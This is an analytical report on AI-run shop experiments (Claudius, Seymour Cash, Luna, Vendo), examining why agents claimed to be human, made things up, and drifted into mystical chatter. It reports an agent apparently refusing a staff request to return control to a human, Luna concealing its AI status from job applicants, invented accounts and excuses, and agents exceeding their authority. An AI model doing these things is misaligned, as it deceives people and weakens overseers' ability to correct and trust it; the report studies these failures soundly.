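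This reading also has a weakness, since it fits almost any reply. If Claudius had said that it was software and could not meet anyone, that too would have been a likely continuation of a prompt that called it a digital agent. The reading doesn't explain why Claudius claimed to be human instead, and kept doing so after several people had objected. It is therefore best taken as a warning against describing Claudius as a suffering shopkeeper. The prompt, the history, the notes and the model's training all remain possible reasons for what it wrote.

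### What each explanation predicts

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly in two cases that Project Vend did not test: a newer model with the phase-one tooling, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the phase-two tooling. The predictions below are inferences from the evidence above.

| Explanation | Newer model, old tooling | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new tooling |
|---|---|---|
| Role in the prompt | Could go either way, since models differ greatly in how fully they take on a role | Fewer identity claims only if the new instructions say plainly what the agent is |
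| Misleading set-up | Suspicion continues, and may grow if the model is better at spotting inconsistencies | Fewer quarrels if the operators describe the set-up truthfully; better business software makes no difference |
| Crowded context window | Fewer lapses if the developer has trained the model for long tasks | Fewer lapses, because separate threads keep unrelated business out of each context |
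| False notes | Fewer inventions to save, but each saved one does as much harm as before | Fewer false records of orders and stock; invented people and meetings can still get into free-text notes |
| Drift from the assistant | Fewer identity claims if post-training holds the assistant's character more firmly | The weakness remains, though short, practical threads set it off less often |
| Likely continuation | Fewer identity claims if training has made "I am an AI" the likelier reply | Fewer identity claims if the new text contains fewer hints of a human owner |

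A steadier phase two would be weak evidence for or against the crowded context window explanation, because either change would have helped if that explanation were right. Drift is easier to test because it places the main weakness in the model, where a customer database or inventory system could not directly correct the activations. Lu and colleagues made such a correction by raising a model's activations back to a set point on the axis whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful answers to prompts designed to exploit a change of character by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

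Anthropic could test several of the explanations without running another shop. It could have Claude 3.7 Sonnet continue Claudius's saved history many times from just before Sarah appeared. Some runs would use the original prompt, some a prompt with a clearer statement that Claudius is an AI, and some a history without the old notes. A newer model could then continue the same text. If the model claimed to be human in only one run out of hundreds, chance would be a larger part of the explanation than is usually assumed. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published such a test.

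## Did later versions claim to be human again?

No second episode like the one in the blazer is known. In its December 2025 report, Anthropic mentions the blazer only as part of phase one and describes no new identity claim in phase two, but it doesn't say there were none. Two smaller incidents count against a clean record. During a test in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Claudius said it had left cash for a reporter, and in 2026 Luna, another Claude agent, may have promised someone a visit.

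### How much time the silence covers

About eight and a half months passed between the blazer episode and Anthropic's December report, but each newer model ran the shop for only part of that time. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, so Sonnet 4.5 had run it for less than twelve weeks when the report came out.

| Model and agent | Longest period the record could cover | Identity claims in the record |
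|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claudius | March 2025 until the undated switch to Sonnet 4 | The blazer episode |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Claudius | 22 May to 18 December 2025 | None in Anthropic's December report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claudius | 29 September to 18 December 2025 | None in Anthropic's December report |
| Later Sonnet, probably 4.6, Claudius | 17 February to 4 June 2026 | None in the founders' Latent Space interview |
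| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Luna | Spring 2026 onwards | One unclear remark about a visit |

A rare lapse could easily fail to appear in so short a time. If an agent has episodes at random, averaging r per month, the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−rt). Phase one had one episode in about a month. At that rate, the chance of going eight months without another is about 1 in 3,000. At one episode a year, the chance is about 50 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 worked for at most 2.6 months, and even an agent that lapsed twice a year would have about a 65 per cent chance of having no lapse in that time.

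The lack of reported repeats is therefore decent evidence that Claudius did not keep having such episodes every month, but not that they had stopped for good. Even this assumes that Anthropic and Andon Labs would have noticed and published every one.

Anthropic writes that "many other such stories arose during phase two" but tells only a few of them. It leaves the newsroom test to the newspaper and does not mention Claudius's remark about the cash, so Claudius could make such a claim without it appearing in Anthropic's report. However, the reporters tried both the old and new set-ups, so the remark alone does not show a relapse in the newer one.

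As the project grew, it became harder to notice whether Claude was claiming to be human. In August 2025, Andon Labs could still check almost every customer interaction by hand across its seven machines. By 2026 it was skimming the logs, and Backlund admitted it was probably missing things. The automated monitors used in 2025 had instructions to look for clear misalignment or obviously harmful content, so they might not have flagged a friendly message offering to drop off a drink in person.

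A day-long repeat of the identity crisis is much less likely to have gone unreported. Anthropic began its December report by recalling the blazer episode and then disclosed several new embarrassments, so it had little reason to hide a second crisis. Petersson also told Lichtenberg that after six months the machine was doing so well that "it started to become a bit boring", which would be an odd description of a shopkeeper that still claimed to be human.

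When an employee reported in phase two that people were taking items from the fridge without paying, Claudius tried to hire that employee as its security officer. The incident gave Claudius an opportunity to claim a body, but Anthropic doesn't report that Claudius offered to stand guard itself.

### The story Graham told on 60 Minutes

In November 2025, Logan Graham told a story on television in which Claudius invites an employee down to the eighth floor. The story could be mistaken for a second episode because CBS News introduces it by writing that Claudius "still occasionally" hallucinates. Taken literally, that wording would place the invitation in phase two, when Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5 was running the shop.

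But "still" is CBS News's word, and Graham gave no date. He was paraphrasing Claudius's reply, which he introduced with "something like". The clothes are the same as in April, and in both cases a customer was trying to find out about an order. Only the eighth floor is new, and it fits Claudius's message to Connor in the first episode, which described where Claudius was standing. Elsewhere in the article, CBS News wrongly credits Claudius with the simulated agent's email to the FBI. A month after the broadcast, Anthropic placed the blazer incident in phase one and mentioned no other.

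Graham was almost certainly retelling the April episode, though only a dated copy of the message could settle it. It is possible that the phase-two Claudius made the claim again, with the same clothes. It had a web browser and could have read about the blazer in the story Anthropic published in June, or it could have found the old apology in its notes. Nothing suggests that either happened.

### Luna's shop

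Andon Labs opened a store called Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Petersson told Latent Space that Luna is "the same agent basically" as the one that runs the vending machines. Luna is therefore useful evidence of how a newer Claude model presents itself, although it has a different job and deals with the public.

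KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes Andon Labs as saying it otherwise let Luna "do whatever it wanted" with the space. Luna's full instructions are not public, so outsiders do not know whether they mention telling people that Luna is an AI.

Luna was least open with job applicants about being an AI. RetailWire, a trade news site, reports that Luna did not tell them unless they asked. Luna said it left this out of the job listing because "it would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, also describes this as Luna's own choice. Applicants had little chance to ask, because the Google Meet interviews lasted only five to 15 minutes and Luna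 did most of the talking.

Backlund told a Latent Space host that the two people Luna hired are "fully aware" that they work for an AI, but he didn't say when they found out. Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, which limits how much Luna's silence could harm them. This doesn't help applicants who spent time on an interview without knowing who was conducting it.

Luna was much more open with customers about being an AI, at least in writing. Andon Market's website described the shop as "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique", above a motto signed "Luna, Owner". Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's name, answered sceptics who suspected a stunt by describing which decisions the agent made without people. Luna also gave a phone interview to Sherwood News, whose reporters knew they were talking to an AI.

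A customer might not have known at first that an AI ran the store. The reporter for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) thought it looked like any other boutique, with human attendants greeting customers. The front had no signs when a New York Times reporter visited, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. But inside, a wooden hand held a phone for talking to Luna.

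Luna said it was an AI when this attracted publicity and didn't mention it when doing so might have put off applicants. Only a few cases have been reported, but this is what one would expect from an agent whose main instruction was to make a profit.

Luna had the owner's role but did not present itself as a human owner in these public statements. Claudius had a similar role in phase one, so the role alone cannot explain its claim about wearing a blazer. Unlike Claudius's business, Luna's advertised itself as AI-run, and press coverage and customers' questions would have kept reminding Luna that it was an AI.

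The strongest sign that a later version claimed to have a body is a remark towards the end of the Latent Space interview. One speaker mentions headlines that Luna "didn't tell people it was an AI and was going to visit". Latent Space attributes the remark to a co-host, but the speaker says "we" as a founder would. The remark could mean that Luna had promised to visit somebody in person, which would be an identity claim similar to Claudius's promise to deliver snacks. But the speaker doesn't quote the message or name the person who received it, and the sentence is garbled enough to allow other readings. This is too little evidence to count as a second case, but enough to avoid declaring Sonnet 4.6 free of the problem.

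Luna did make other things up. RetailWire, citing NBC News, reports that it said the store sold tea when it didn't. When someone asked why the shop was closed at the weekend, Luna said it had decided to give the team a break. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had scheduled people for those days, lost track of the scheduling tool and started keeping the rota in its own text files, which became a mess. After talking to the employees, it seems to have decided not to open and then come up with a nice explanation afterwards. Claudius had also covered up its confusion with a story, about an April Fool's joke, but Luna's explanation didn't imply that it had a body.

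### Claiming to be human and failing to mention being an AI

Luna's silence towards applicants and Claudius's claim about wearing a blazer both misled people about who was on the other end. Claudius said something false about itself and stuck to it when employees objected, which is a failure of coherence. Luna's stated reason for keeping quiet was that the store was "AI-operated", so it was working from a correct description of itself but lacked candour. These are descriptions of behaviour, and neither case shows what a model believes, if it believes anything. A more coherent model could even be less candid, because an agent has to keep track of what it is in order to conceal it well.

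Claude Sonnet 4 produced a milder example in 2025. After a customer persuaded one of Andon Labs' agents to look for new language-processing algorithms, the agent wrote an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on behalf of "a B2B services company" with a client. The agent did not claim to be human, but it signed the email "Operations Agent", which many readers would probably have taken to be a person's title. A human reviewer stopped the email.

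Anthropic treats these cases differently in its rules for Claude. In January 2026, it published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. The constitution says Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. The word "sincerely" allows for games, such as a user asking Claude to play a human character. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human. Under the constitution, deception includes deliberately creating a false impression through true statements or selective framing.

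Claudius's conduct on 1 April 2025 would have broken these rules. If RetailWire is right that Luna answered applicants who asked whether it was an AI, Luna kept to the rule against denial. Its interviews are harder to reconcile with the broader rule on false impressions. Leaving a fact out of a job listing is not always deceptive, but Luna left out that it was an AI because it expected the truth to change what people did. It then held interviews in which most people would assume the interviewer was human.

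The published text could not have shaped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 4.5, which were all released before it appeared. Anthropic may have trained some models on earlier drafts. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, confirmed in December 2025 that the company had trained Claude on such a document, after a user extracted a version of it from Claude Opus 4.5. It is not publicly known whether Sonnet 4.5 was trained on a draft. Of the models known to have run one of these shops, Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, is the first that the finished text could have influenced.

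A written rule would not have been enough. Anthropic's first constitution for Claude, from 2023, already included a principle favouring answers that did not imply a human identity or life history. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released almost two years later, still claimed to be human and told customers to look for its red tie.

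## Which business and memory lapses went away?

By the end of 2025, Claudius had mostly stopped selling goods for less than they cost, and neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs had reported it inventing another payment account. Discounts had become much rarer. But Claudius still believed customers' claims without evidence and made offers it had no authority to make. In 2026, a related Andon Labs agent, Vendo, lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made.

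### Forgetting and bad judgement in phase one

A coherence lapse and a bad decision can cost a shop the same amount of money, but they need different fixes. An agent that contradicts its own records may only need an easier way to see them, while one that has the facts and still chooses badly needs clearer instructions or a better model. Claudius was told to make a profit, so every bad deal loosely contradicted its instructions. The distinction is useful only if a coherence lapse means contradicting something more specific, such as a recorded cost or an announced policy.

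Claudius invented a Venmo account. Anthropic says it told customers to pay into the account, while Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius was making payments to it, which contributed to the shop's cash-flow problems. Anthropic's version is more likely, because its list of Claudius's tools includes no way to send money. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon Labs had not designed the shop to take orders, and that it got a real Venmo account after people began placing them. Claudius may therefore have learned the account name from a passing message, which is easier to forget than a line in the system prompt. If the right name was still in its records, the error was a coherence lapse as well as a fabrication.

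Claudius sold below cost in two ways. When employees asked for metal cubes, it quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. That was poor judgement rather than a coherence lapse, because a guess doesn't contradict any record. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of cubes that Claudius then priced at less than it had paid. This was a coherence lapse, because Claudius could have checked the purchase price. Claudius also guessed delivery times, usually too optimistically.

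Turning down the $100 offer for Irn-Bru was simply a bad decision. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock, but it doesn't return to the request in any account. Andon Labs had wanted similar caution from its entrepreneur, but it was wrong here because a single customer was offering $85 more than the drink cost.

Claudius was also slow to adjust its prices. It tracked its stock and reordered when supplies ran low, but it raised a price because of high demand only once, when Sumo Citrus fruit went from $2.50 to $2.95. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that a nearby staff fridge held the same drink for free.

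Claudius showed bad judgement in giving Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although one of them told it that they made up 99 per cent of its customers. If everyone spent about the same, this amounted to a price cut of nearly 25 per cent across the whole shop. Claudius also had a coherence lapse when it announced the end of discount codes and then handed them out again within days.

Employees found other ways to pay less. Lewis-Kraus reports that they made up discount codes that Claudius accepted, and that one person got 100 per cent off. In Anthropic's video, transcribed in Learning Library, an employee recalls posing as the company's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a 10 per cent discount code for followers. When someone mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the supposed influencer a free tungsten cube. Other employees then claimed to be influencers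 too.

Claudius may have brought the codes back because it forgot its announcement or because customers persuaded it to. Later evidence suggests that forgetting was not the whole problem. In August 2025, Andon Labs listed giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake among its agents. If those instructions were in the system prompt, the model received them at every step, so the agents still had them when they gave the discounts.

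### What the new tools and procedures fixed

In June 2025 Anthropic blamed many of the mistakes on missing tools and prompts that weren't careful enough. It proposed stronger prompts, better search, customer records and regular reflection on how the business was doing. Most of these became part of phase two. The table pairs each lapse with the changes most likely to affect it. These pairings are inferred, because Anthropic seldom says which change was meant for which lapse.

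| Phase-one lapse | Kind | Relevant change in phase two | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Venmo account | Fabrication | Payment links | No further case reported |
| Prices and delivery times quoted without research | Poor judgement | Web browser; required check before quoting | Higher prices and longer waits, both more realistic |
| Stock priced below its purchase cost | Coherence lapse | Purchase cost always in view | Better margins, with exceptions such as branded hats |
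| $100 offer turned down | Poor judgement | None specific; reminders could prompt a second look | No comparable offer reported |
| Discounts abolished, then restored | Coherence lapse | Stronger prompts; supervisor | Far fewer discounts |
| Trouble remembering customers and orders | Memory | Customer records (CRM); reminders; parallel branches | No separate result published |

The requirement to check price and delivery time has the best evidence behind it. Anthropic counts it among its most effective changes and says the research tools also helped a lot.

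Anthropic compares the procedure to office bureaucracy, in which checklists serve as "a kind of institutional memory". The comparison fits an agent like Claudius particularly well, because a loss on one cube might have dropped out of its context window by the time it sells the next. A human shopkeeper would probably remember the loss. A standing instruction to check the price works even when the context window contains no record of the earlier mistake.

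Payment links probably helped for a similar reason. They let Claudius collect money in advance, and a working link sends the payment to the right account, so Claudius no longer had to write out an account name from memory. Neither Anthropic's December report nor the founders' 2026 interview mentions another invented account. This is modest evidence, since a customer who received wrong payment details could have resolved it privately.

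The effect of the customer records and reminders is harder to judge. Anthropic's performance chart shows when the CRM software was introduced, but Anthropic gives no count of forgotten orders before or after. Like Claudius's notes, these tools are only as accurate as what the agent enters.

Better records did not guarantee correct sums either. In one message, Seymour Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. The error is trivial, but it is a coherence lapse within a single message, so neither a long history nor a missing record can explain it.

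Some goods still sold at a loss. Hats with the shop's own brand name, Vendings and Stuff, sold very cheaply, and Anthropic says it is not entirely sure why. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* puts the loss at 50 per cent per hat, based on Anthropic's product chart. Merchandise was mainly the job of Clothius, the design agent, and Anthropic does not say whether Clothius saw the same cost display as Claudius. Some types of tungsten cube did become profitable, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself.

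Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after the supervisor arrived. Anthropic also credits better prompts and employees beginning to tire of asking for deals, but it does not separate the effects of the three.

### A newer model that still gave things away

Underpricing continued after the change from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4. Andon Labs reported in August 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. One of its examples is an agent running on Sonnet 4 in an unnamed office.

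The agent announced a Happy Hour in which everything cost $1, including special orders. When a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, it added one to the order for $1. It also offered $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, then asked to buy 1,000 of these credits for $1,000. The agent first offered him $1,000 of credit, but agreed to $50,000 after he told it to do the maths correctly. Moments later, it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just bought. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000.

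Most of this was terrible judgement, but the agent also seems to have lost track of the facts. When somebody questioned whether the business could afford the Happy Hour, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert that called Ben's $1,000 a "major cash injection" and said the business might go bankrupt without it. If the published excerpts are in chronological order, the agent had already accepted that payment in its own store credit when it called it cash.

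The same alert listed about $493,345 in costs and $40 in revenue, so the agent could work out that the scheme was ruinous once it tried to assess it. It eventually cancelled Happy Hour orders. Andon Labs says reminding agents of their profit goal and of what is feasible often brings them back on track. A required price check has much the same effect before the agent has promised anything.

Another case from August was mainly a fault in the tooling. Andon Labs' Slack integration showed agents only users' names. People created a profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The agent had little or no way to tell apart two people with the same name, so even a very careful model could have been fooled. Nobody placed the order, because a human still had to approve purchases. Andon Labs does not say which model was involved.

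### When the shop began to make money

Anthropic's chart of weekly profits covers all locations combined from March to December 2025. According to The Decoder, it shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October onwards. Anthropic is a little more cautious, writing that loss-making weeks were "largely eliminated" as phase two progressed. A speaker in the video transcribed in Learning Library says the second part of the experiment made "a modest amount of money".

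Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out just before the run of profitable weeks began, so it may explain the improvement. But the date Claudius switched to it is not public, and much else changed in the same months. Anthropic's chart of the business's performance marks the CRM software, the second San Francisco machine and the openings in New York and London. Neither chart shows how much each change contributed to the improvement.

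Opening more locations can also make a business look steadier without making the agent any better. After the expansion, good sales in London could offset a poor deal in San Francisco that would have shown up as a loss when there was only one shop. Anthropic has not published profits by location.

Profit is also a poor measure of coherence, because a shop with high margins can still give customers false information. The chart is evidence that Claudius became better at pricing, which is consistent with Anthropic's description of more reliable sourcing and sensible margins. It is only weak evidence about whether Claudius became better at remembering what it had told people.

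### Onions, a security officer and a human CEO

In the phase two lapses that Anthropic describes at greatest length, Claudius or its supervisor accepted a claim without checking it or agreed to something outside its authority. Lost records had little to do with these lapses.

The onion deal began when a product engineer asked whether the shop would contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash looked up two suppliers and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. The shop would pay the engineer the difference if they then cost more than $0.65 a pound, and the engineer would pay the shop the difference if they cost less.

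At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would have owed $60. It would have been betting on the price of onions without stocking any, and the published terms include no fee for taking that risk. Neither agent saw a problem. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law against such contracts, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised.

Seymour Cash had found suppliers and a range of prices, which was some of the research the new procedures were meant to encourage. But the required check covered price and delivery time, not whether a contract was legal. Procedures like these prevent mistakes that their authors have already seen. The onion deal contradicted no known record or instruction, so it was a failure of judgement.

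Claudius's response to reported thefts from the fridge came closer to a coherence lapse. It first asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although it did not know who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

When a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied, "This would need CEO approval anyway". One of Seymour Cash's messages says that all financial decisions need the CEO's approval. If that rule already applied, Claudius had gone against it by negotiating a wage, and its reply suggests that it had access to the rule all along, so better storage would not have helped.

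The clearest coherence lapse of the three happened during the vote to name the supervisor, a new AI agent. Claudius was supposed to run the election. Anthropic reports that an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and that a colleague said their whole part of the organisation had voted for it. Claudius believed this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual CEO.

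Petersson gave Latent Space a somewhat different account. He said someone first convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had confirmed that every Apple employee backed the name "Jimmy Apples". That added 164,000 votes, which Claudius called "revolutionary for democracy". Another man later persuaded it that the vote was about who should be CEO, got his friends to vote for him and won.

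In Petersson's version, the new CEO resigned the next day. In Anthropic's, the people overseeing the project had to take back control and give the post to Seymour Cash. Both could be true if the resignation was how the overseers took back control. The accounts also differ on whether Claudius confused the two questions on its own or someone talked it into doing so. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable on this point because the company wrote it months earlier, but it leaves out much of a thread that, according to Petersson, had hundreds of messages.

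Either way, Claudius lost track of the task it had been given. It also had no working method for counting votes. A list with one vote per named employee would have excluded the 164,000 Apple staff and the unverified block of colleagues. The election took place before Seymour Cash started work, so Claudius may not yet have had most of the phase-two tools. The election is therefore weak evidence about how Sonnet 4.5 performs with the full set.

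In the onion and security cases, the agents backed down as soon as someone corrected them. That was an improvement on the blazer episode, in which Claudius argued with people who told it the truth. But an agent that readily accepts corrections may also accept false ones. In the Happy Hour, the agent gave way when Ben "corrected" its figure from a sensible $1,000 to $50,000. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems arose because training models to be helpful made the agents act like a friend who wants to be nice.

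Better memory does not stop an agent from following customer instructions it should ignore, and can even make it follow them for longer. Anthropic's staff, for example, persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. In the Happy Hour case, a customer similarly got the agent to rate people's "trust" and "business" in every message, and Andon Labs thought it prioritized those scores over profit.

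Backlund told Latent Space that by 2026, with a later Sonnet model, Claudius was generally better at not quoting prices that were too low. He also described a new kind of lapse. During a discussion of an Amazon purchase, Seymour Cash said it would buy the item itself and ordered Claudius not to. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message in time, so it completed the purchase and cheerfully reported it just below the order to stop. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders.

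Claudius had not yet read the instruction, so it had not forgotten it. Two agents working at once can contradict each other even if both have good memories. Requiring agents to check for new messages before paying would reduce the problem. The mistake also went further than it could have in phase two, when a human had to take part in every purchase.

### Vendo and the forged letter

Before its June 2026 conference for chief operating officers in Arizona, Fortune gave Andon Labs' agents a harder test of handling many orders. Vendo had to get essential items for attendees, and Fortune's journalists immediately tried to make it fail.

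Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. One editor then used Claude to forge a letter on hotel notepaper, naming senior Fortune staff and telling Vendo to treat a request as officially approved, but Vendo rejected that too. According to Lichtenberg, it also refused when a staff member asked it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Suspicion of strangers is useful in a shopkeeper, but refusing to hand over control would be a serious fault if the person asking had the authority to do so.

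The rejected letter is uncertain evidence of progress since the election, in which Claudius accepted votes on one person's word, because Lichtenberg does not say what the letter asked for. Petersson responded with relief that it was not so easy to get illegal goods from AI, which suggests that the letter supported a request for something forbidden. Claudius had been good at refusing such requests even in phase one. Lewis-Kraus writes that it politely turned down requests for methamphetamine and medieval weapons. Vendo may have rejected the letter because of the goods, without having become any better at spotting forgeries. A forged letter asking for 50 ordinary phone chargers would have tested that skill more directly.

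Vendo did worse at ordinary record-keeping. It lost track of orders and recorded purchases it had not made. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. "When it has a singular task, it's really good," Petersson told Lichtenberg, but a hundred parallel requests were too much for it.

Vendo probably ran on Claude. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026), the description of a video about the test, says that Andon Labs' technology is "powered by Claude". Vendo's exact model is uncertain because that description covers the firm's agents in general and gives no version, and Andon Labs has also run agents on OpenAI models. Sonnet 4.6 is a reasonable guess because Luna's shop used it that spring. If so, a model a year newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still saving false notes when it had too much to do.

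Andon Labs had tried to solve the same kind of overload that Vendo had by splitting Claudius into parallel branches. Neither Fortune nor Andon Labs says whether Vendo was also split this way. Even if it was, separate branches would have kept the conversations apart but would not have checked whether a note about a purchase was true. The tooling could do that by marking an item as bought only after the seller had sent an order number.

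## What did the supervisor agent change?

After Seymour Cash, the supervisor agent, was put in charge of Claudius, the shop gave far fewer discounts but more refunds, and Seymour approved most of the favours Claudius requested for customers. The pairing also produced a new kind of coherence lapse. Some nights the two agents talked until morning, and their business reports turned into mystical slogans. By 2026, on a newer model, they had mostly separate jobs and worked together better.

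### How Seymour Cash worked

Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius had not been prioritizing the shop's finances. When people asked for something free, a helpful assistant would naturally say yes. Andon Labs therefore added a second agent and prompted it "super hard to be super capitalistic". Anthropic hoped that a boss would put Claudius under more pressure to perform and stop it from giving out discounts and free items.

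Seymour Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a management method that pairs each goal with a number. It could tell Claudius, for example, to sell 100 items in a week or to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel Anthropic had created for the agents, where they also discussed strategy. A speaker in Anthropic's video, transcribed in Learning Library, says Claudius was responsible for talking with employees and Seymour Cash for the business's long-term health.

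Both agents ran on the same Claude model and differed only in their instructions, their tools and the text each had read. A second copy can catch an error that the first made because it lacked information or was under pressure from a customer. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from the model's training, since both copies had the same training.

In the same message that got its revenue gap wrong, Seymour Cash praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75 and banned margins below 50 per cent. It signed off, "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." The message also required the CEO to approve all financial decisions, but Anthropic does not say whether software enforced this rule. If the rule existed only in messages, Claudius could break it by failing to ask for approval.

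The message gives the day's revenue as 208 per cent of target, which implies a target of about $197 a day, and correctly puts revenue so far at 17.7 per cent of the quarterly goal. But the stated gap between revenue and that goal is $63.55 too small. It would have been correct for revenue of $2,712.75, so Seymour Cash may have combined figures from two different moments or subtracted incorrectly. An ordinary program could have calculated the gap from the revenue figure and prevented either mistake.

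### Fewer discounts, more refunds

Anthropic reports that after Seymour Cash became CEO, discounts fell by 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash rejected more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many, or about 89 per cent of the total.

Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash, the CEO, typically started out as a tough boss who watched the margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. The longer the two agents discussed something, the closer their views became. Claudius had been talking to the customer, so the CEO probably heard the customer's case from an agent that already sympathised with it.

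A high approval rate doesn't prove that the supervision was bad. Some requests may have deserved approval, such as a refund for an order that never arrived, and having to ask for approval may have discouraged Claudius from proposing its worst ideas. Anthropic has not published the requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many approvals were mistakes.

Nor can anyone outside work out whether the shop kept more money as a result, because Anthropic gives the changes without the starting amounts. Suppose that in an average week before the CEO arrived, the shop lost D dollars through discounts, G through giveaways, R through refunds and S through store credits. If the average size of each stayed the same, the weekly change in income would be:

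change in income = 0.8D + 0.5G − 2R − S

The original refund amount counts twice because tripling refunds adds two for every one the shop gave before. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop had been losing $500 a week to discounts, $200 to giveaways, and $100 each to refunds and credits. The changes would leave it $200 a week better off. If refunds had started at $250, it would be $100 a week worse off.

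Even this formula is too simple. The average sizes probably changed, since refunding one tungsten cube can cost more than many small discounts on drinks. Refunds also tend to rise with sales, even if the shop is no more generous. And the CEO was not the only cause of the fall in discounts.

Anthropic suspects that the business may have started to make money in spite of its CEO, Seymour Cash. The timing also gives little reason to credit the agent, which probably arrived after the heavy losses of the spring but months before the steady profits that began in October. In the video, a speaker says the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their architecture changed, but those changes also included Clothius and possibly the parallel branches.

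Seymour Cash was also no better than Claudius at spotting a bad idea. It drew up the onion contract itself, and it accepted forged board documents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom.

### Talking all night

People at Anthropic and Andon Labs sometimes found in the morning that the two agents had been chatting since the previous evening. In the log Anthropic published, Seymour Cash announces "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and an "ultimate final achievement". It writes that the business has gone from nothing to $527 plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents" after 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius calls this "the absolute pinnacle of achievement", repeats the slogans in capitals and adds its own list of "ultimate completion metrics".

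The exchange still has the form of a business report, with a duration, a revenue figure and a geographical breakdown, but some of the content is fabricated. Claudius never had machines on more than two continents, and its pipeline of orders could not have been infinite. The $527 could be real, since it isn't far from the $408.75 that Seymour Cash had praised as a good day. The conversation was also a coherence lapse, because an agent told to put profit first spent the night on messages that produced no sales. Each message cost money to generate, and Backlund complained to Latent Space that the agents were "just burning tokens" and sending each other endless emojis.

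Claudius's list includes 27 notes documenting the journey. If it saved them, it could have reread them on later days and started using the same language again. Anthropic does not say whether the notes existed or whether anyone deleted them.

In the blazer episode, Claudius had argued with people who kept telling it that it was wrong. During the agents' overnight conversations, nobody was there to disagree, and each agent treated the other's last message as a triumph. Neither agent is known to have claimed to have a body or misled a customer during these conversations.

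Andon Labs also looked for the pattern across the agents' whole message history. It converted the messages into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A language model then labelled the resulting groups, and Petersson recalled that one label included the words "religious", "existential" and "transcendence". These messages were common enough to form their own group, but he did not say what share of the total they made up.

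### The same pattern in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic had seen similar conversations before Seymour Cash existed, and described them in its May 2025 system card for Claude 4. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Researchers connected two copies of Claude Opus 4, the larger of the two Claude 4 models, and gave them minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom".

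In 90 to 100 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns the copies in most conversations were discussing themes such as cosmic unity. Some conversations ended in Sanskrit, emojis or blank space that stood for silence, and one contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic counted words in 200 of these conversations and found "eternal" in 99.5 per cent of them, on average about 54 times each.

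Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points. The company had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way.

Unlike the two copies, Claudius and Seymour Cash had jobs, but a job does not reliably prevent the drift. Anthropic also ran automated safety tests that gave the model a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and in about 13 per cent of them it entered the same state within 50 turns. In one, Claude Opus 4 began with a plan for a criminal network, including darknet nodes and cryptocurrency laundering, and ended with lines about a "gateless gate" and a "pathless path".

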